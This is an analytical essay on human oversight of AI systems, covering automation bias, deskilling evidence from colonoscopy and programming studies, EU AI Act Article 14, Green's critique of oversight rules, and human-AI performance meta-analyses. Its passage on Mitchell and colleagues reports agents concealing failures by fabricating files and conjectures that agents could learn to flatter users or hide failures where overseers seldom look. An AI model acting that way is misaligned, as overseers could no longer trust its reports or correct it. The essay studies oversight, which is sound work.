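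Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, the paper behind the MIT announcement, turn this into a mathematical model. They express each side's evidence as the logarithm of the odds, so that independent evidence can simply be added. A person who neglects correlation decides by the sign of

*ℓ*<sub>H</sub> + *β* × *ℓ*<sub>A</sub>

where *ℓ*<sub>H</sub> is the person's evidence, *ℓ*<sub>A</sub> is the AI's, and *β* is the person's trust in the AI, with 1 meaning no discount. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Advice can then make the person less accurate if *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2, which at full trust means that more than half of the AI's evidence is old news. It does so when the AI has less than (*β* + 2*λ* − 2)/*β* times as much evidence as the person. With full trust and 90 per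 cent overlap, this threshold is 0.8.

In the model, double-counting lowers accuracy only slightly on average. Someone who is right 76 per cent of the time alone would fall to about 75 per cent at worst, with full trust in the advice and 90 per cent overlap. This average includes cases where the advice is right, so double-counting could still do more damage when the advice is wrong. But it explains the film experiments poorly, because people who would otherwise have said "I don't know" had little evidence of their own to count twice.

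Correlation neglect also plays only a minor role in Kong and colleagues' own data. They used ChatBench, a study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older AI models. The estimated overlap was only 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Llama-3.1-8b, and the data ruled out the strict form of the theory, in which people ignore overlap completely. These workers trusted the models so little that double-counting would have made them less accurate than they were alone only if the overlap had exceeded about 86 per cent. The study did not include professionals who read the same file as the software, and their overlap may be much higher.

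### When people reject good advice

The ChatBench workers relied on the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. They gave its advice little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. When their own answer differed from GPT-4o's, they chose GPT-4o's 70 per cent of the time, whereas weighing the same evidence correctly would have led them to choose it about 92 per cent of the time.

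Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reluctance "algorithm aversion" in 2015. It is a form of what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, people may reject accurate recommendations because they overrate their own ability, have seen the system make mistakes, or cannot see how it works. The same person can accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. The physicians who gave up correct answers when the model cited a supporting source also rejected about two-thirds of its correct advice when they saw no such source.

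Experts may be less prone to automation bias in their own work than laboratory studies suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of AI advice and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks that resembled their real jobs. Of the studies that found bias, five used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave experts unfamiliar tasks. Only three had experts do realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence of bias.

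The pattern is suggestive, since people paid by the task have a good reason to accept whatever the screen recommends and move on. But the survey rests on few studies, and its count is unreliable because it lists one study twice among the nine and its three groups add up to ten. A small study may also fail to detect a bias that exists. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions had a very large effect on the radiologists, even though they were experts doing a familiar task.

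A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying an AI, but this is limited evidence against automation bias. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a chatbot interviewed some patients and prepared an assessment for the specialist. The specialists' notes for these patients, including the diagnoses, tests and treatment plans, were statistically indistinguishable from their notes for other patients. But if the chatbot's assessments were mostly sound, doctors who copied them would have written much the same notes as doctors who didn't. Detecting copying would require cases where the chatbot was wrong, whether the errors were planted or occurred naturally.

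### What makes people follow or resist

People probably give AI advice more weight when they see it before answering themselves. ChatBench workers had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's, and they gave its advice too little weight. People in the film experiments could see the advice before committing to an answer, and they gave it a great deal of weight. Ziadeh and Knoche also report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view. Making people answer first is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes a person think before accepting advice. But the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, including their questions and how often the AI was right, so comparing them does not show how much the order contributed.

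People also resist wrong advice better when they have something to check it against. Most participants in the film experiments had only a faint memory of a scene, while physicians could judge whether a source supported the model's answer. In ChatBench, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for choosing between the worker and the AI based on the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on each question. With the weaker model, the real workers did 1.4 percentage points better than this rule, probably because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. Material to check against helps only people who can interpret it, which may be why the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones.

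Ziadeh and Knoche found that people rely on AI more for harder judgments, where they have to predict the future, weigh many variables, or work from mixed evidence. AI may also be less reliable in these cases, so people may depend on it most when its advice is more likely to be wrong.

A system's record affects how people treat its next advice. The radiologists saw 10 correct suggestions before the first wrong one, whereas people who have seen a system fail may reject even its good advice. But people can only react to failures they hear about. If tenants' appeals go to another department, the clerk who approved the decisions may never learn that any were wrong.

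## How skill and judgement weaken when a system does the work

A clerk who never hears which approvals were wrong cannot learn from them either. Complacency and automation bias can set in within an hour. The third premise, that checking weakens as a system runs reliably and unattended, also covers a slower loss of skill. After a year of approving recommendations, the clerk may have forgotten how to work out a benefit by hand, and a clerk who joined after the software arrived may never have learned. More time to check would not help either of them much, because they might not know what to look for in the payslip.

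### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens to people who run chemical plants and other industrial processes. Her argument has five steps:

1. Designers think of operators as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and has to take over when something unusual happens.
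2. The operator loses the practice that taking over requires. A practised operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. An unpractised one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, and can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.
3. Knowledge fades along with manual skill, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn what works by trying it and seeing the result.
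4. The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but an emergency allows no such preparation.
5. Until the emergency comes, the operator has to watch, which people do badly for more than about half an hour when little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

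When a person has to take over from an automated system, something has usually gone wrong. The job then requires more skill than usual, but automation has left the operator with less. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

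She also described a problem that training can't solve. An organisation that installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people can't sensibly ask a person to confirm that each decision is right. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. The problem applies to an AI system that finds cancers doctors overlook, but hardly to the benefit software, since a clerk can recognise a yearly bonus on a payslip.

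*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's studies and a few observations. At one plant, for example, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge gives good reasons to expect skill to fade, but she did not measure how quickly or how much it fades.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who take over from automation they were only watching tend to respond more slowly and less well than people who were in control all along. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris, who published a classic experiment on it in 1995, attributed it partly to a loss of skill and partly to a loss of situation awareness, which is a person's perception and understanding of what is going on.

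In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When it failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions. People kept more awareness when they had more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because automation had led them to receive information passively instead of actively working on it.

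People can be out of the loop, meaning they have lost track of the work a system is doing, even if they still have the skills to do it. This can happen during a single experiment, which is too short for anyone to forget how to navigate. Training alone does not solve this problem. If the benefit software crashed, a clerk fresh from a course on benefit rules would still need time to find out where sixty half-processed files stood.

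Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents cause the same problem, because users must track the agent's plan, the tools it has chosen and everything it has already done. They cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple faults.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

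The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months or so before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most, and that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

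A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. One important change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking.

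The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers the missing data on time important and thinks that differences between the two groups of patients probably remain. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have been much more informative, because a similar drop there would have pointed to a cause other than AI.

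The results on days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent without AI a few months earlier. In trials, AI typically raises the detection rate by about a fifth, which would have brought it to about 34 per cent. A change in patients or workload would explain why the later rates were low both with and without AI. Deskilling could also explain this, but only if the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel the whole benefit of the software.

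The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall drop. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, which could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. But the overall rate fell at all four centres, so one unusual centre cannot explain the drop.

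Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have lost the habit of searching thoroughly more than the skill of recognising adenomas. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience and are unlikely to have forgotten within months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking the images. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marks may search less thoroughly without them, but they could regain the habit quickly once the software has gone.

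A Norwegian trial offers some evidence that using AI weakens doctors' skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in each period.

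| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes a lasting loss as large as the best estimate from Poland (0.69), though the Polish estimate also has a wide interval.

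The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either. By the last phase, the inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The trial also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, so its results would not show whether doctors had become worse at finding them.

Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear after people stop using AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which draws on the Polish study but not the Norwegian one, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

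### Failing to learn a skill

The evidence that AI can keep people from acquiring a skill is stronger in one respect, because researchers can randomly decide which learners get AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library. Only some had an AI assistant, and all of them then took a quiz without AI.

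The programmers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, against 67 per cent for the others. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), a skill programmers also need to check code written by AI.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper about AI in software development, concludes from this study that the way people use AI determines how much they learn. Learners who asked the assistant about concepts scored above 65 per cent, about as well as those without AI. But the learners chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts might have learned well anyway. The paper also cites a ten-week study of 32 undergraduates in which those who relied more on AI gained less skill, though this may be because struggling students turn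 to AI more often.

Shen and Tamkin tested programmers soon after a single session, so those who used AI might have caught up after a few weeks with the library. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other controlled experiments. AI often improves people's work at the time but leaves their unaided ability unchanged or lower, and the result depends heavily on how the AI helps. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments measure learning in small groups, while companies' records cover far more users but do not show what those users learn.

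Bainbridge warned in 1983 that the next generation of people monitoring automated plants would lack the skills their predecessors had gained by running the plants by hand. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* predicts a similar problem in software. New programmers used to learn by fixing bugs and writing routine features, which AI can now do, so companies may eventually run short of senior people who can judge AI's work. A quiz after one session cannot confirm a prediction about whole careers, but the quiz results are what one would expect to see early on if the prediction were true.

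### Weaker judgement

Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared a chatbot that gave people instructions, one that gave answers, and one that gave both. His *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), which seems to summarise the same research, reports that direct answers were associated with greater reliance on the chatbot over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

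This is broader than automation bias in a single decision, because it links earlier use of the chatbot to later mistakes. For example, a clerk who has been given finished decisions for months may do worse with the next faulty one than a clerk who has only been given hints on how to read a payslip.

However, the errors people missed were obvious, so they may still have been able to recognise them but not looked. To show that their judgement had weakened, a researcher would also have to test them on similar problems without the chatbot. They would need practice if they did worse than people who had never used it, but if they did as well, the problem would be misplaced trust, which a warning or a visible failure might correct.

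Evidence from everyday use is even less direct. In 2026 Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs of what they call disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. They found severe signs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though the rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment.

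Mitchell and colleagues cite this as evidence that people can enjoy interactions that weaken the independence and scepticism oversight requires. The ratings support the claim about enjoyment. Sharma and colleagues identified a risk to people's judgement but did not measure a decline, because they studied transcripts and did not test anyone before and after using Claude. Transcripts can show that a chatbot endorsed someone's delusion, but not whether the person would have been less deluded without it.

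### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues draw on findings like these to claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents get fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and practise their own work, and so become worse at the things supervision requires. As agents become more capable, people have to step in less often, so they are less prepared when they do, as Bainbridge warned.

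The evidence better fits the narrower claim that people lose or fail to gain skills when they stop doing the work themselves. Some of the effects that the slogan attributes to oversight probably have another cause. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study learned less because an assistant did part of their work, and supervising the assistant was at most part of the reason. A senior clerk who handled half the files by hand and audited the software's decisions on the other half might keep every skill. The narrower claim still covers most overseers of AI agents, because people generally use agents to avoid doing the work.

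Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make agents harder to supervise. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 plans, of which 100 are bad, and users approve all the good ones. Alert users reject 80 of the bad plans and approve 920 plans in total, of which 20 are bad. Tired users reject only 20 of the bad plans and approve 980 in total, of which 80 are bad. The approval rate rises from 92 to 98 per cent, which looks like progress, but four times as many bad plans are counted as successes.

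If developers train the next version on these approvals, it may learn to write confident summaries and simple plans that people approve without much thought. Users would then check even less, making the next round of approvals less reliable. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval as a substitute for correct work.

The evidence for each step varies:

| Step in the loop | Evidence |
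|---|---|
| People check less after many requests | Measured, but open to other explanations: Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on |
| People who hand over work lose the skill to check it, or never gain it | Measured for learning in one session; conflicting results for loss of an existing skill |
| Developers train agents on careless approvals | Conjecture: training on human feedback is common, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no count of careless approvals |
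| Training makes plans easier to approve without thought | Conjecture, based on a similar problem in chatbots, which learn to flatter users |
| Easier plans make people check even less | Conjecture for agents, though physicians did trust wrong answers more when a source seemed to support them |

Mitchell and colleagues are right to call the loop "potential", because every step must hold and they have direct evidence for only some of them. Developers can also interrupt it by rewarding agents for code that works rather than for plans that users approve. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems. They see this as another reason not to count on human feedback to correct a model, but it may also reduce the influence of careless human approvals on training.

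They also worry that an agent might learn what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and hide its failures there. They cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. But an agent can conceal a failure without having learned what its overseer overlooks, so this more specific worry is still conjecture.

### Whether the effects are small or temporary

Budzyń and Romańczyk's comments respond to people who think the effects are small. Detecting adenomas in 60 fewer patients per 1,000 would be a serious loss, especially among such experienced doctors. But the size of the drop does not make AI more likely to be the cause, since a change in patients could also cause a large drop.

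The Norwegian results are evidence against a permanent loss of skill, but they are less reassuring about oversight, because overseers usually have to take over while the system is still in regular use. Skill that the clerk would regain three months after the office stopped using the software is no help on the morning the software crashes. The Polish doctors, who worked with AI on some days and without it on others, were in a situation closer to an overseer's.

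None of these studies fully tests the third premise, because none measured both how many errors people catch and how well they work by hand after months of supervising a reliable system. The short-term evidence that people fail to learn is fairly good, but the evidence that experts lose existing skills is weak and mixed. The premise therefore rests mainly on lapses of attention and misplaced trust, which researchers have measured more directly.

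### Whether people adapt

Mitchell and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people will learn to supervise agents as they learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete. They argue that a search engine user only has to judge a page, while an agent's user has to authorise actions while following a long plan. They also cite people's reports of lost concentration and a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Finally, they say that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust.

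The comparison with search engines is the most convincing of these, although it shows only that adapting is difficult. The brain recordings are weak evidence of a lasting loss, since people can be expected to think less about an essay while a chatbot is writing it. Rapid change could help or hurt, since a new version with unfamiliar faults might make people more alert.

People seem to adapt when they have a reason to, one experiment suggests. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the weaker AI put in more effort, spent longer on the résumés, learned to work with the AI better and ended up more accurate than recruiters with the better AI. The improvement came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

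This partly supports the objection, because people did learn to supervise a system that was often wrong. But it supports Bainbridge more, because a better system gave people less reason to learn and left them less accurate. If agents keep improving, their users will see fewer of the failures that teach them to check. The experiment does not show what would happen with a system so good that recruiters could follow it blindly and still do well.

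### Whether the skill is still needed

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division, and a hospital where AI is always available might accept clinicians becoming worse at detection without it if patients did better overall. The strongest version of this objection is that AI systems will become so reliable that nobody needs to oversee them.

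Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations and safety frameworks still require oversight. The point about advances holds for today's systems, but the one about regulations is weaker because lawmakers could drop a requirement that no longer served a purpose. They also argue that a perfect agent is unrealistic because users want different and sometimes incompatible things. They may well be right, but deciding what one wants from an agent takes different skills from finding a fault in its code.

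Bainbridge's analysis offers a more practical way to decide which skills to keep. If a plant can shut down cheaply and safely when its automation fails, its operators do not need to be able to run it by hand. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so somebody or something has to be able to stabilise it. In the benefit office, nobody needs to remember how to type the letters, because a printer fault only delays them. But the clerk needs to know how a yearly bonus affects a claim as long as the office relies on the clerk to notice when the software gets it wrong.

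## Whether a human overseer makes a system safer

The benefit office relies on its clerk to catch the software's errors, but there are good reasons to expect the clerk to miss many of them. People who accept this still disagree about what to do.

Some argue that the law should still require human oversight, because even a well-designed system carries some risk and a person can notice an unusual case and stop the system before it does harm. European lawmakers wrote this requirement into the AI Act.

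Another view is that the human reviewer should be removed wherever the system does better alone, because a person reviewing a more accurate system may introduce more errors than they correct. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it made an automated check the default for its coding agent, because the check had stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers had.

Gaube and colleagues would keep human overseers but redesign their jobs. They argue that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people, train them and give them time. It should also divide the work. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, a system designer might check many reports for a fall in accuracy that nobody would see in a single one, and a compliance officer might order the developers to retrain the model.

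### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, either builds oversight measures into it or identifies measures for the organisation that will use it. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

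- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces;
- stop it safely.

All of this applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. Two reviewers who each caught 30 per cent of errors would together catch 51 per cent if their misses were unrelated. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistakes.

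The clause on automation bias requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, but nobody has to show that they resist it. As Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the duty to enable this awareness falls on providers, and providers do not set the overseer's workload. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find it odd that Article 14 names automation bias but omits other psychological effects that matter as much, such as exhaustion.

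It is also unclear how a regulator would check compliance. A stop button is easy to test, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises automation bias, as an unsolved problem.

Nobody can yet say whether Article 14 reduces harm, because the EU has postponed it. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to set out how providers can comply (Data Protection Report, 2026). Public authorities may have until August 2030 for systems they already use, under a separate rule listed in FPF's *EU AI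 Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

### Green's case against requiring a person

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

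Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches protects people. A single click can satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions. Discretion helps only if people override the right outputs, and they often override the wrong ones. US judges, for example, frequently rejected an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. On meaningful involvement, Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system.

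Green's second argument is that requiring human oversight legitimises flawed systems, because it lets officials adopt a tool they would otherwise have to fix or reject. His best example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the tool's errors and biases but let judges consult it in sentencing if they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it cannot change a sentence, and that the court's worries about its accuracy remain if it can.

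The case is good evidence that officials cite human discretion to defend a doubtful tool, but weaker evidence that they would have rejected the tool without that defense, though the Wisconsin court did make discretion a condition of using it. Showing that oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse systems would require comparing what similar agencies bought with and without such a rule.

Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms also has exceptions. He mentions a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the mistakes of a tool that scores families for risk. Michigan's fraud findings held up better when an investigator had handled the case, though the investigators may have had stronger cases to begin with.

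Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than letting governments run algorithms alone. An agency must first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public then reviews this justification, and the agency cannot use the algorithm without approval. Robodebt might not have passed such a review, since its pilots had already shown that few people replied to the letters. But the quality of a review depends on the people who carry it out, and Green's proposal has no more of a track record than Article 14 does.

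### Taking the blame

A person who cannot prevent a failure may still have to answer for it. Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system and its builders. Elish writes that the person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions", in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*.

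Observers tend to blame the nearest operator because that person's failure to step in is the easiest part of the accident to see. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the operator is also often the easiest person to sue, but often not the most culpable. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which is about military AI, says operators may fail to step in because they have too little time to decide, rely on wrong information, or trust a system that has needed little supervision until then.

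Green describes what happened after police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigation, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If that figure is right, an officer would have had to reject 24 matches for every one worth pursuing. The investigators could have done more to check this match, but they had not chosen the system.

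The operator is sometimes partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the driver as a moral crumple zone because the automated system had failed too. But the NTSB, which investigated the crash, found that the driver had been looking at her phone and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Attention predictably drifts when someone's job is to watch a car drive itself, so Uber was partly at fault too.

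### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

A short calculation shows how a reviewer can correct many errors and still leave a system less accurate. Let the system be right in a share *a* of cases. Let the reviewer correct a share *c* of its errors and keep a share *k* of its right outputs, spoiling the rest. The pair is then right in a share

*a* × *k* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

of all cases. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time and the reviewer corrects 30 per cent of its errors. In 1,000 cases the system gets 900 right and 100 wrong, and the reviewer repairs 30 of the wrong ones. A reviewer who keeps 98 per cent of the right outputs spoils 18, so the pair scores 91.2 per cent, a little better than the system alone. A reviewer who keeps 95 per cent spoils 45, and the pair scores only 88.5 per cent.

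Both reviewers correct the same number of errors, so an office that counted only successful corrections would rate them equally, even though one helps and the other does damage.

The more accurate the system, the fewer correct outputs a reviewer can wrongly change before the two together do worse than the system alone. The table shows this limit for a reviewer who corrects 30 per cent of the system's errors.

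| Accuracy of the system alone | Right outputs the reviewer can afford to spoil |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 13 |
| 90% | 1 in 30 |
| 99% | 1 in 330 |

The best argument for removing the human reviewer is that an accurate system leaves few errors to correct and many correct outputs that the reviewer could make wrong. This applies even to a reviewer who never gets tired.

But a less accurate system can be safer, because some errors do more harm than others. The reviewer who spoils 45 outputs and repairs 30 still reduces harm if each error repaired would have done more than 1.5 times as much harm as each one introduced. If the software's mistakes cut off people's rent money and the reviewer's mistakes only delay a payment by a day, an office might sensibly prefer the pair that scores 88.5 per cent.

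### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The paper measures differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results typically spread. A *g* of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

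People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. They did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The second result depended heavily on which one that was:

- Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- Where the AI was better than people, the combination fell short of the AI, by 0.54.

In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human oversight would be weaker where the AI does better than staff, which is often where organisations adopt it.

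These experiments mostly used systems older than today's chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People with AI again did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Newer AI has evidently not solved the problem, although the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few experiments tested the AI alone.

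AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the new analysis. The researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage, so an error by the agents could have affected many results. Such errors are unlikely to account for all of the conclusion, because it matches the one from 2024.

Neither analysis shows that the benefit office should remove its clerk. Both compare a person and an AI working together with whichever did better alone, which an office can know only if it has tested both on its own cases. They also average over all errors, so they can't show whether people catch the few that do the most harm. Most of the experiments tested people using AI to make decisions, which is a different job from supervising a system for months.

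The newer analysis gives some support for redesigning the job. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. As of 2024, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that easily divided tasks may differ in other ways, so the division itself may not explain the better results.

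### Cars with and without a driver to watch them

Cars offer a real-world comparison. Driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes, but the driver must watch constantly and be ready to take over. Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

People supervise assisted driving badly at least some of the time. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, The Straits Times reports. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published a review of Autopilot crashes. In 211 of them, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle in front of it although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These crashes don't show how often drivers fail to step in, because nobody files a report when a driver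 takes over and prevents a crash.

Tesla's own figures are much more favourable. For the third quarter of 2025 it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot in use and one for every 993,000 miles driven without it. Critics object that people use Autopilot mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, found little evidence in 2024 that this kind of partial automation prevents crashes.

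Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, found that up to January 2025 Waymo's driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes per mile that caused a serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian. Kusano and his co-authors work for Waymo, but they took the crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, so outsiders can check the count.

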